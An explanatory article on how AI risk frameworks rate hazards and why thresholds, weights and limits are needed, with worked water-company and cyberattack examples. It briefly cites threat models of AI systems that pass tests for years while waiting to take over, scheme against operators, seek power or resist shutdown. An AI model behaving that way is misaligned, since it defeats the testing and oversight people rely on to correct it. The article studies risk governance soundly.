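# How to set acceptable risk thresholds for AI systems from descriptive risk frameworks

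## What descriptive risk frameworks say about an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk framework is a document that helps people find and manage the ways an AI system could cause harm. Government agencies, standards bodies, companies and university researchers publish them. Some frameworks list dangers. Others are questionnaires for a development team to fill in before launch, or scales for rating a system's hazardous characteristics, which are properties such as autonomy or long-range planning that can contribute to harm.

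Many of these frameworks are descriptive. They list and sort sources of risk, but they do not weight each source or specify how much risk is acceptable. A company deciding whether to release a system needs a risk threshold, which is a limit on acceptable risk expressed as likelihood and severity of harm.

### The basic vocabulary of risk

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, distinguish two standard definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it more narrowly as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51, and its definition is the natural one for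 a limit on harm. The probability is measured over a stated period or number of uses, and the severity in deaths, money or another unit.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates the hazard from the event that follows and the consequence of that event. For weapons of mass destruction, for example, the hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts the capability as the hazard even though the same biological knowledge also serves medical research, and concedes that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), expresses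 a similar doubt about goal misspecification, where a system's goal differs from what its designers wanted. Engineers generally accept that this is a hazard, but the paper raises the question of whether it is one in every system or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming against its operators.

Whether a hazard leads to harm also depends on its surroundings. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin et al., 2023) treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Exposure covers where the system is deployed and how far the hazard could reach. Vulnerability depends on how well prepared people are to avoid or limit the damage. A model that can write working attack code creates little exposure in a sealed laboratory and a great deal on a public website. A hospital running old software is more vulnerable to such attacks than a bank with a security team.

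Risk frameworks define these terms differently. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) place hazards outside the AI system and call the system's internal weaknesses vulnerabilities. A tendency to seek power is a hazard as Matteucci and colleagues use the term, but it looks more like a vulnerability under Xia and colleagues' definitions. Two assessors using different definitions could therefore enter the same property in different columns of the same form.

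Risk management usually follows a set order, which Ziosi and colleagues divide into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI tool that decides how urgently patients need to see a doctor. During planning, the hospital writes down a risk acceptance criterion, which is any stated condition under which someone may take a risk. Here, the tool may wrongly send home at most one dangerously ill patient per 100,000 patients. Staff then identify what could go wrong, for instance that the tool misreads symptoms in small children. During analysis, they estimate likelihood and severity, and a trial points to four dangerously ill patients wrongly sent home per 100,000. During evaluation, they compare this rate with the criterion and find that the hospital cannot accept the tool as it stands. For mitigation, the hospital has a nurse check every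 child's case, which lowers the rate to one in 200,000. The risk that remains, called the residual risk, meets the criterion.

A descriptive framework might have prompted the staff to think of the children. It would not have supplied the figure of one in 100,000.

Frameworks differ on when to set the acceptable level of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists this step after identifying and assessing hazards, in a process that repeats throughout a system's life. The order matters because a team that picks the acceptable level after seeing the trial results can pick one that its product already meets.

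### Descriptive and procedural frameworks

The distinction between descriptive and procedural frameworks comes from the mapping study by Xia and colleagues. In November 2022 they collected 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations, leaving out academic papers. They classed 13 as procedural and three as descriptive: Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a recommended practice from the engineering association IEEE, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then in draft.

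Descriptive frameworks offer general guidance for organisations to adapt, and Xia and colleagues found no direct inputs or outputs in them to analyse. A procedural framework, by contrast, has inputs, steps and outputs. Development teams usually provide the inputs by answering set questions, and the output is an assessment report, or at least a record of the answers. The Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool also automatically calculates risk and mitigation scores and an overall level of impact.

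Their distinction concerns how concrete the steps are, so it does not exactly match whether a framework has weights and limits. Any tool that calculates a score must combine the answers by some rule, which gives each answer a weight even if no one has defended it. Someone must also decide how high a score is too high. Following a procedure does not make the answers objective either. Xia and colleagues found that the frameworks rely mainly on assessors' subjective judgements, which can be biased.

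### Yampolskiy's matrix of causes and timing

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy produced one of the earliest descriptive schemes. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by when it happens and what causes it. Three of the causes are external to the system (someone's deliberate act, a mistake, or the environment), and the fourth is the system's self-modification. This gives a grid of eight cells, shown here with one of his examples in each.

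| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | (a) Military robots and cyber weapons | (c) Goals out of line with human values | (e) An AI extracted from an extraterrestrial signal | (g) A "seed" AI that improves itself and comes to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | (b) A hacker reverses the sign of the objective, and a system meant to cure cancer maximises cases | (d) The system misinterprets a spoken command | (f) A cosmic ray flips a bit that keeps the system friendly | (h) The system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

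A user of the matrix takes an account of how things went wrong and assigns it to a lettered cell. This is useful for checking that a list of dangers has no obvious gaps. It is much less useful for judging a particular product, since one deployed chatbot could be hacked, contain undetected bugs and suffer a hardware fault, which would put it in cells b, d and f at once. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most problems fit several categories and says he put each where it was most likely to occur.

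The grid does not record likelihood or severity. The cosmic ray and the deliberately built weapon get cells of the same size, although Yampolskiy calls such hardware faults highly unlikely and argues that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. He makes these judgements in the text, without figures. He describes the paper as "essentially a classified list". The examples are also dated. One of the few from a real product is IBM's Watson, which began swearing after learning from bad data.

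Later researchers have extended this kind of sorting. Chin describes six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved, and whether the harm spills over to third parties. The largest effort, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. It classifies the risks by the entity that causes them, by intent and by timing, and separately by seven domains of harm, such as misinformation or misuse by malicious actors.

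Counting the frameworks in such a catalogue that mention a risk measures how often people have written about it, not how much weight it should get. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI agents interacting, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems themselves. Slattery and colleagues take these figures as a sign that future taxonomies may need wider coverage, which is nearly the opposite of giving these risks a low weight.

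### Property X

Matteucci and colleagues look for the characteristics that make a system dangerous regardless of who operates it or where it runs, whereas Yampolskiy asks how a system became dangerous. They use the name "Property X" for a cluster of characteristics that includes agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning. They argue that systems with a lot of Property X are more likely to seek power or resist shutdown in pursuit of their goals.

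One descriptive framework rates the danger of an AI system on two axes, capability and Property X. Under this framework, a system high on both is dangerous unless researchers have solved the alignment problem, that is, found a way to make its goals match human intentions. The framework's analogy is power generation, where a large electricity supply from high-carbon sources changes the climate, but a large supply or some use of coal has little effect by itself.

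The paper illustrates the scale with its own ratings of seven systems, which reflect how things looked in 2023. It rates AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures), facial recognition and Tesla's driving software "none/low". A simulated, evolving worm gets "low" and ChatGPT "low/medium". CICERO, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, gets "medium", and GATO, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, gets "high".

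The short reasons beside the ratings are more informative than the ratings. The authors say the worm has agential planning and very little strategic awareness. They say ChatGPT has no agency and no strategic planning, only a potential for strategic awareness through modelling what its users want, yet they rate it above the worm. Potential awareness seems to have counted for more than actual planning. Breadth seems to have counted as well, since CICERO plans strategically in one restricted domain and GATO across many, although their first definition of the cluster does not include breadth. The authors were evidently weighing the characteristics against each other, but they do not state the weights, so another rater could not reproduce the results from the definitions alone.

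Matteucci and colleagues acknowledge that the cluster has no consensus definition and that nobody has yet made it measurable. They expect that experts rating systems independently would largely agree, but they report no test of that. They argue that a vague concept can still guide policy while better measures develop. This is a reasonable argument for starting work, and it may be enough to justify closer scrutiny of some systems. But it is a weak basis for refusing permission to a particular system, because the developer could fairly ask what rating the system would have needed.

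The paper comes close to setting a threshold in two places but doesn't specify the level in either. The authors list a cap on how much Property X any system may have among the strategies for avoiding catastrophe, but they go on to explore a different strategy, steering research towards systems low in the property. Later they suggest that regulators write a scoring rubric and require any system above "a certain level" to undergo red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), benchmarks and audit logging before its developer can proceed. They also propose indicators for choosing which systems to examine in the first place, such as computing power, training time and degree of human supervision, but give no figures for them.

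### Four dimensions of AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, split a similar cluster into parts and give each part a scale. They are concerned with AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals through their own actions with limited outside control. The four dimensions are:

- autonomy, from A.0 (the system acts only as a person dictates) to A.5 (it performs all tasks without oversight), adapted from the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles;
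- efficacy, from E.0 to E.5, which is the agent's power to affect its environment;
- goal complexity, from GC.0 (no goal) through breaking a goal into subgoals to GC.5 (generating its own goals without limit);
- generality, from G.0 (no ability in any domain) through mastery of a single task to G.5 (the whole range of human cognitive tasks).

Efficacy is the most elaborate of the four because it combines two separate judgements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider how much the agent can change within its environment and whether that environment is simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output) or physical.

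| Environment | No impact (observation only) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

This table contains an aggregation rule, a rule for combining several ratings into one result. If we leave out the observation-only column and number the three environments and the three remaining levels of impact each from 1 to 3, every entry equals the sum of its two numbers minus one. One step up in impact therefore counts as much as one step from a simulated towards a physical environment, so an agent with complete control of a simulation rates E.3, the same as an agent with slight influence on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer no evidence for the equal steps. They call the table initial guidance, and note that the weighting of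 the three environments may need adjustment and that speed, scale or reversibility could be added.

They then rate four systems on all four dimensions and call the resulting list of ratings an agentic profile. The systems are now old, and their value is in illustrating the method.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
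| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tool use) | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

A profile holds much more information than a single "medium" or "high". The profiles show that the Waymo car scores highly for acting physically and with little supervision, and that ChatGPT-3.5 reached people only through text. Profiles also change. Giving a language model access to other software can raise its efficacy without changing the model itself, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

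They do not combine the four ratings into an overall score, so the table does not show whether the car or Claude is more hazardous. They do attach recommendations to single dimensions. An agent at A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a means for people to override it. They come closest to setting a limit at A.5, arguing that full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited. This has the form of a risk acceptance criterion, but an assessor would still have to decide what counts as "robustly" and "significantly".

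### NIST and the question of tolerance

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, focuses on an organisation's work rather than a system's properties. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides that work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's context and possible impacts, "measure" covers testing and tracking risks, and "manage" covers responding to them.

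Unlike the academic schemes, the framework has a specific place for a threshold. Under "map", an organisation documents its risk tolerance, which is its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and records the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact. Under "measure", it shows that the system's residual risk does not exceed that tolerance. The hospital made the same comparison between four and one.

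NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the framework that defines its terms, states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST holds that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use. It says organisations should follow existing law and sector guidelines, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none. Suppose two companies each estimate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that the same system will leak patients' medical records. If one has documented a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000, the first can deploy the system and the second cannot, although both have followed the framework.

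This restraint is defensible because NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and no single figure would suit both a film recommender and a medical device. But it means that the party that gains from deployment may also decide how much risk is reasonable. NIST gives firm advice only where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, when it says development and deployment should cease until the organisation can manage the risks. It does not say how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as present.

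NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A notice on the framework mentions one change, which the White House requested in July 2025. It would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and has no bearing on risk tolerance.

In its roadmap for the framework, however, NIST lists guidance on trade-offs between the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and on methods for developing reasonable risk tolerances, as work still to do. Descriptive frameworks in general lack the two corresponding pieces, which are weights for comparing a change in one factor with a change in another, and an acceptable level of risk. Without them, a list of hazardous characteristics is not enough to make a decision. People must decide what the threshold is meant to measure before they can sensibly trade autonomy against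 generality. The weights can then come from expert judgement or from a causal model of how harm arises. The remaining steps, in order, are to choose the acceptable level, settle who has the authority to set it, and create a test that an actual system can pass or fail.

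## Why a list of hazardous characteristics cannot settle a decision

In this invented example, a water company is considering two AI agents. System A adjusts the pumps and chemical doses at a treatment plant, and staff step in only when something unusual happens. System B plans projects across the whole company, from hiring to laboratory research, but affects the world only through employees who act on its advice. An assessor rates both systems from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on the four dimensions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed.

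| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| System B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The company has money for one thorough safety review, so it wants to know which agent is more hazardous. It also has to decide whether either agent may run at all. It cannot answer either question from the ratings.

### Ranking the two agents

Without weights for the factors, an assessor can call one system more hazardous than another only if it rates at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one. System A is higher on autonomy and efficacy, and System B is higher on goal complexity and generality, so the assessor cannot say which is more hazardous.

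Real profiles have the same problem. The four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated form six pairs, three of which are incomparable: the Waymo car with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Waymo car with ChatGPT-3.5, and AlphaGo with ChatGPT-3.5. Adding factors can make a framework more complete but also less useful for ranking, because longer lists tend to leave more pairs incomparable. If ratings were independent of each other and never tied, one system in a pair would rate higher on every factor in only one case in eight with four factors, and one in 512 with ten.

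In practice, ratings are often correlated, because a system that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. For example, *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents run an online shop, bases its overall score 70% on business results, 20% on reliability and 10% on continuity. When the researchers recalculated the scores with 50% for business results and 40% for reliability, only two of the seven models changed places. Counting business results alone left the order unchanged. The weights mattered so little because the reliability scores implied by the published figures put the models in almost the same order as their business results.

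But changing the weights can change whether a model passes even when it doesn't change the ranking. The top model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.700 under the original weights and 0.614 on business results alone. With a pass mark of 0.65, it would pass under the original weights but fail on business results alone.

To rank A and B, the company has to decide how much weight to give a step on each factor. A is ahead by two steps on autonomy and two on efficacy, while B is ahead by three on goal complexity and two on generality. If every step counts the same, B is more hazardous by five steps to four. If each step of autonomy or efficacy counts more than 1.25 times as much as a step of the other two, A is more hazardous. The definitions of the four factors give no reason to prefer either weighting. Using a single weight per factor also assumes that every step on a scale matters equally, but going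 from occasional supervision to none may matter far more than going from constant supervision to slightly less.

The company also needs to know how the factors combine. Adding the scores assumes that each factor contributes the same amount of hazard whatever the others are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's position doesn't fit this assumption, because they object to full autonomy but would partly relax that objection where an agent's efficacy is wholly contained. If autonomy multiplies the effect of efficacy, A's scores of 4 and 4 give 16 and B's scores of 2 and 2 give 4, so A looks four times as hazardous as B on these two factors. Adding the scores gives 8 and 4, which makes A look twice as hazardous.

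Averages can also hide a serious failing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, for any weighted average of two or more factors, a system can have the better average and still be worse on the factor that matters most. With four equally weighted quality scores between 0 and 1, a system that scores 1 on three and 0 on the critical one averages 0.75, which beats a system that scores 0.7 on all four. The paper concludes that a composite score can be used to rank systems that already meet a safety limit but should not be used to decide whether they meet it.

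The same difficulty arises when a company combines whole risks instead of ratings. Ziosi and colleagues find that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers often omit the criteria for doing this or leave them implicit. They describe a principle from general risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The water company could then offset the risk from System A by repairing old pipes. Under a stricter rule, one unacceptable risk would rule out the system whatever else the company did. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear which approach should apply to the most advanced AI.

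### From a risk to an unacceptable risk

Suppose the company settles all this and concludes that A is more hazardous than B. It still does not know how likely A is to hurt anyone, or how badly. A would get the same four ratings at a plant that supplies 500 people and at one that supplies 500,000, although the worst accident could be a thousand times larger at the second. The ratings would also be the same whether or not a laboratory checks the water before it leaves the plant, even though the check makes an accident much less likely.

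Engineers can fill this gap, at least roughly. Suppose they study the plant and estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that A will overdose the water and make about 200 people ill. The company now has a proper statement of risk, with a likelihood and a severity, but it does not yet know whether the risk is too high.

More measurement will not settle whether to switch the agent on. A longer trial might change the estimate to 1 in 1,200, but the plant manager and a resident could both accept that figure and still disagree about how much danger the residents should have to bear in return for cheaper water. To conclude that a risk is unacceptable, someone has to add a premise about what people ought to put up with, and no one can derive that premise from data about the agent.

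A survey of the residents would provide useful evidence about their preferences, but it would not settle the decision. If 70% said they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance, someone would still have to decide whether the majority's view should bind the other 30%, who drink the same water.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list some of the value judgments that setting a limit requires: how much a human life is worth, how much future generations and the environment count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are very uncertain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours putting numbers on risk wherever possible, but warns that numbers alone are not enough. It describes a persistent problem in AI governance, the lack of widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

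*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) describes two laws that show why a threshold matters. United States law limits how many kilowatt-hours of electricity a refrigerator of a given size may use per year, so an inspector can measure a refrigerator and say whether it passes. New York City's law on AI in hiring and promotion requires independent auditors to test a system for bias and requires publication of the results, but it sets no specific threshold for compliance, so auditors have no legal limit to compare their measurements with.

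### What fills the gaps by default

The water company will make a decision even if nobody openly chooses weights and a limit. A default will then take their place, and different defaults can lead to different decisions.

| Rule | System A | System B | More hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four ratings | 3.0 | 3.25 | B |
| Number of ratings of 4 or more | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Number of ratings of 5 | 0 | 1 | B |
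| Average with autonomy and efficacy counted double | 3.33 | 2.83 | A |

Equal weighting is probably the most common default. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed test of whether robots stay within their permissions and under human control, has 22 adjustable weights. The paper acknowledges that they are not empirically calibrated and calls equal weighting a "neutral default", but its design gives more weight to measures in smaller groups. It splits the overall score equally between four groups of measures, then splits each group's share equally among its members. One group has three measures and another has six, so the rate at which a robot uses forbidden abilities counts for one twelfth of the total, and the delay before a human override takes effect counts for one twenty-fourth.

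To guard against this, the paper sensibly recommends publishing the score on each dimension, recalculating the ranking under at least three sets of weights, and flagging any change in the order. If the water company followed this advice, it would find that its ranking of A and B depends on the weights.

Rescaling can hide weights as well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ranks models by a capability score that gives half the weight to general tests and half to specialised ones. Before averaging, it rescales every test so that the worst model scores 0 and the best scores 1. If models score between 88 and 90 on one test and between 20 and 80 on another, the two-point spread on the first becomes as large as the 60-point spread on the second. Adding a model with an extreme result would also change the existing models' scores.

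A composite score in an assessment report is a sign of default weighting if the report gives no reason for the weights, or only a reassuring adjective. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI risks, gives 35% of its score to likelihood and impact, 15% each to three other components and 10% each to two more. It describes these weights as "balanced" and suited to public-facing systems that are not safety-critical. It leaves weights for healthcare and infrastructure to future work, so the water company would have no good reason to use the defaults.

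Counting warning signs is similar to weighting them equally. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security organisation, has a draft scoring system that rates an AI agent on ten traits, including autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. The assessor gives each trait 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the scores. The total determines how far to raise the severity of a software flaw towards the maximum of 10. Under OWASP's default settings, a flaw with a severity of 6.0 rises to 6.8 if the agent scores 1 for autonomy and tools and 0 for the other eight traits. The flaw also rises to 6.8 in an agent that scores 1 only for memory and for taking instructions in ordinary language, although the first agent can act on critical systems without anyone's approval and the second cannot.

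OWASP's guidance lists autonomy, tools and language as the traits that most influence the misuse of tools, but the formula counts all ten traits equally for every kind of risk. OWASP warns users not to average scores across different flaws, because the difference in harm between 5 and 6 may not equal that between 9 and 10. Adding up the ten traits requires a similar assumption about equal steps. In a report, this equal counting appears as a tally, such as "two of four indicators high". A reader should look for the reason a rating of 4 raises a flag and a rating of 3 does not.

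Assessors sometimes use their own judgment in place of the missing weights. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which covered the danger of AI automating research and development. By then Claude Opus 4.6 scored too near the top of most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Sixteen employees of the developer are a small group with a stake in the result, although people who use a model every day know a lot about it and a survey is better than one manager's impression. METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had disclosed the survey. Outsiders have little to examine when a report doesn't describe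 how assessors reached their view.

Reports usually express intuitive judgments of risk as adjectives. For example, Anthropic (2026) concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that catastrophic risks from deploying the model "remain low given our current mitigations". "Low" can mean that the estimated probability is small or that it is small enough to accept. Readers need a figure to assess the first claim and a limit to assess the second.

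The last default is to choose the limit after seeing the result. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that their risk estimates are acceptable. If the water company sees the estimate of 1 in 1,000 and only then declares anything below 1 in 500 tolerable, System A passes, but the comparison hasn't tested anything. A limit that first appears in the same document as the result is a warning sign, particularly if the result falls just inside it.

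Companies can have good reasons to change a risk limit as they learn more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safety measures required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each. Anthropic published a substantially different version on 24 February 2026. To judge a particular model release, a reader should check which version of the policy was in force when testing began and whether the company explained any later change.

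### The case for leaving a framework descriptive

There are still good reasons to publish a framework without weights or limits. The first, which NIST gives, is that acceptable risk depends on context and is likely to change over time. Piorkowski and colleagues give examples of factors that matter more in some settings than in others. Fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and a model behind a company firewall may need less protection from hostile inputs than a public one. A single set of weights would make systems easier to compare but would fit many of them badly.

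People also have different values, so a framework that put a price on a human life or set a fixed trade-off between privacy and safety would lose many of the users who now find its list of hazards helpful.

Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, concede that estimating the risks of advanced AI is extremely hard. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Companies know most about what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A strict limit may also tempt companies to understate the risks. A numerical threshold set early may be wrong, and hard to remove once laws and contracts refer to it.

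The main reply is that companies accept risk whether or not they state a number. Koessler and colleagues write that companies that develop and deploy these systems "necessarily accept some level of risk". In their example, releasing a model might raise by 0.01 percentage points the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, and a company that releases the model accepts that increase. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reports that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind used in aviation. It argues that developers were instead setting one implicitly through their choice of safety measures, and that most outsiders could not tell what it was.

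This reply is decisive against a developer that says it is too early to decide how much risk is acceptable and releases its model anyway. It has less force against NIST, which publishes a framework but does not release models. NIST's refusal to pick one figure for every organisation is compatible with each organisation having to pick its own. The reply also shows only that every release implies some level of accepted risk, not that anyone can calculate it. If the true chance of an accident at the water plant could be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a limit of 1 in 1,000 will not tell the company whether to switch System A on. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, not determine them.

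Differences in context are a reason to set different limits in different settings, but each setting can still have one. Omitting a numerical limit from a framework does not resolve disagreement about values. The developer's values then prevail without discussion, and the people exposed to the risk may never learn what those values were. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, without a risk tolerance accepted by society, AI developers can use the language of safety engineering to make claims that nobody can verify.

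A limit on harm is less likely to lock in mistakes than it may seem, because companies can still change how they meet it. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage over rules that prescribe particular safety measures. The limit itself can still be wrong, but Anthropic's revision of its policy shows that at least a voluntary limit can change. Thin evidence is the most serious problem because it makes every limit harder to apply, but it does not justify releasing a system. NIST notes that a risk that cannot be measured is not necessarily high or low, and accepts that in some settings a framework like its own may be of little use until people know how to specify a tolerance.

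A framework can therefore reasonably omit the figure if it requires the user to supply one. The water company could keep its four ratings as a checklist of what to investigate. Before its engineers begin the trial, it could also write down its limit for illness from the water supply, with a date and reasons.

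## Deciding what the threshold measures

The water company wants to write down its limit for illness before the trial begins. It must specify what "at most 1 in 1,000" measures, because an engineer could read it as the yearly chance of an accident, the chance that a particular resident falls ill, or the share of all residents who fall ill. The company must also decide whether to count accidents that its staff would have caused without the agent.

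Developers of the most advanced AI must first choose whether to set a limit on harm itself or on something easier to measure that tends to go with harm.

### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself. Koessler and colleagues use each for a different purpose, because the quantities that are easiest to measure are the least directly connected to harm.

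| | Compute | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | What a model can do in tests | Likelihood and severity of harm |
| When a figure is available | Before training starts | Once there is a model to test | Once analysts have worked out how harm could arise |
| Reliability | Easy to count, but only loosely related to harm | Fairly firm results, but tests can miss abilities | Directly about harm, but estimates are very uncertain |
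| Best use | Choosing which models to examine | Triggering safety measures | Deciding where capability thresholds should lie |

Lawmakers have used compute because a company can predict it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, specifies that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

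In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a transparency report for a model below that threshold. The largest models may still be above it, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

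Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 since June 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

A lower threshold would help only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 after about 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly gain for models catching up with earlier ones, which would shorten that time to between seven and ten months. The lower threshold would also cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning,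 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

A single total also doesn't show how a developer used the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Yet reasoning training appears to have improved the model far more per operation than pre-training did.

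Compute is therefore a weaker filter than it was when lawmakers chose these figures, and Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only as a filter. It is still useful for finding large new models early, but a law meant to cover the most capable models needs a second criterion. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

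Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Developers would have to reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour before crossing each limit. Loss is a more direct measure of ability than compute, but Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit based on loss alone would therefore not account for abilities gained at that stage.

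Capability tests measure those gains directly but can understate them. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents' measured abilities change when testers give them more computing power. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite gains of up to 59% on a simulated attack on a company network when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text), with no sign of levelling off. A capability threshold that does not specify a computing budget is therefore more lenient than it looks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

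Risk depends partly on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared, so even a perfect test of the model would not measure it. Risk estimates include these factors, but the methods for producing the estimates are immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on the state of the art. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

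### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first define how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm. It would use this map to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit, and which safety measures would bring it back down. The company would rely primarily on the resulting capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

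Suppose a developer decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its analysts believe 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Without the model, the yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 20 in 10,000. A model that finds known software flaws faster might raise each group's chance to 1.2 in 10,000. That would add 4 in 10,000 to the yearly figure, within the limit of 10 in 10,000. A model that can carry out a whole intrusion unaided might raise each group's chance to 3 in 10,000, which would add 40 in 10,000, four times the limit.

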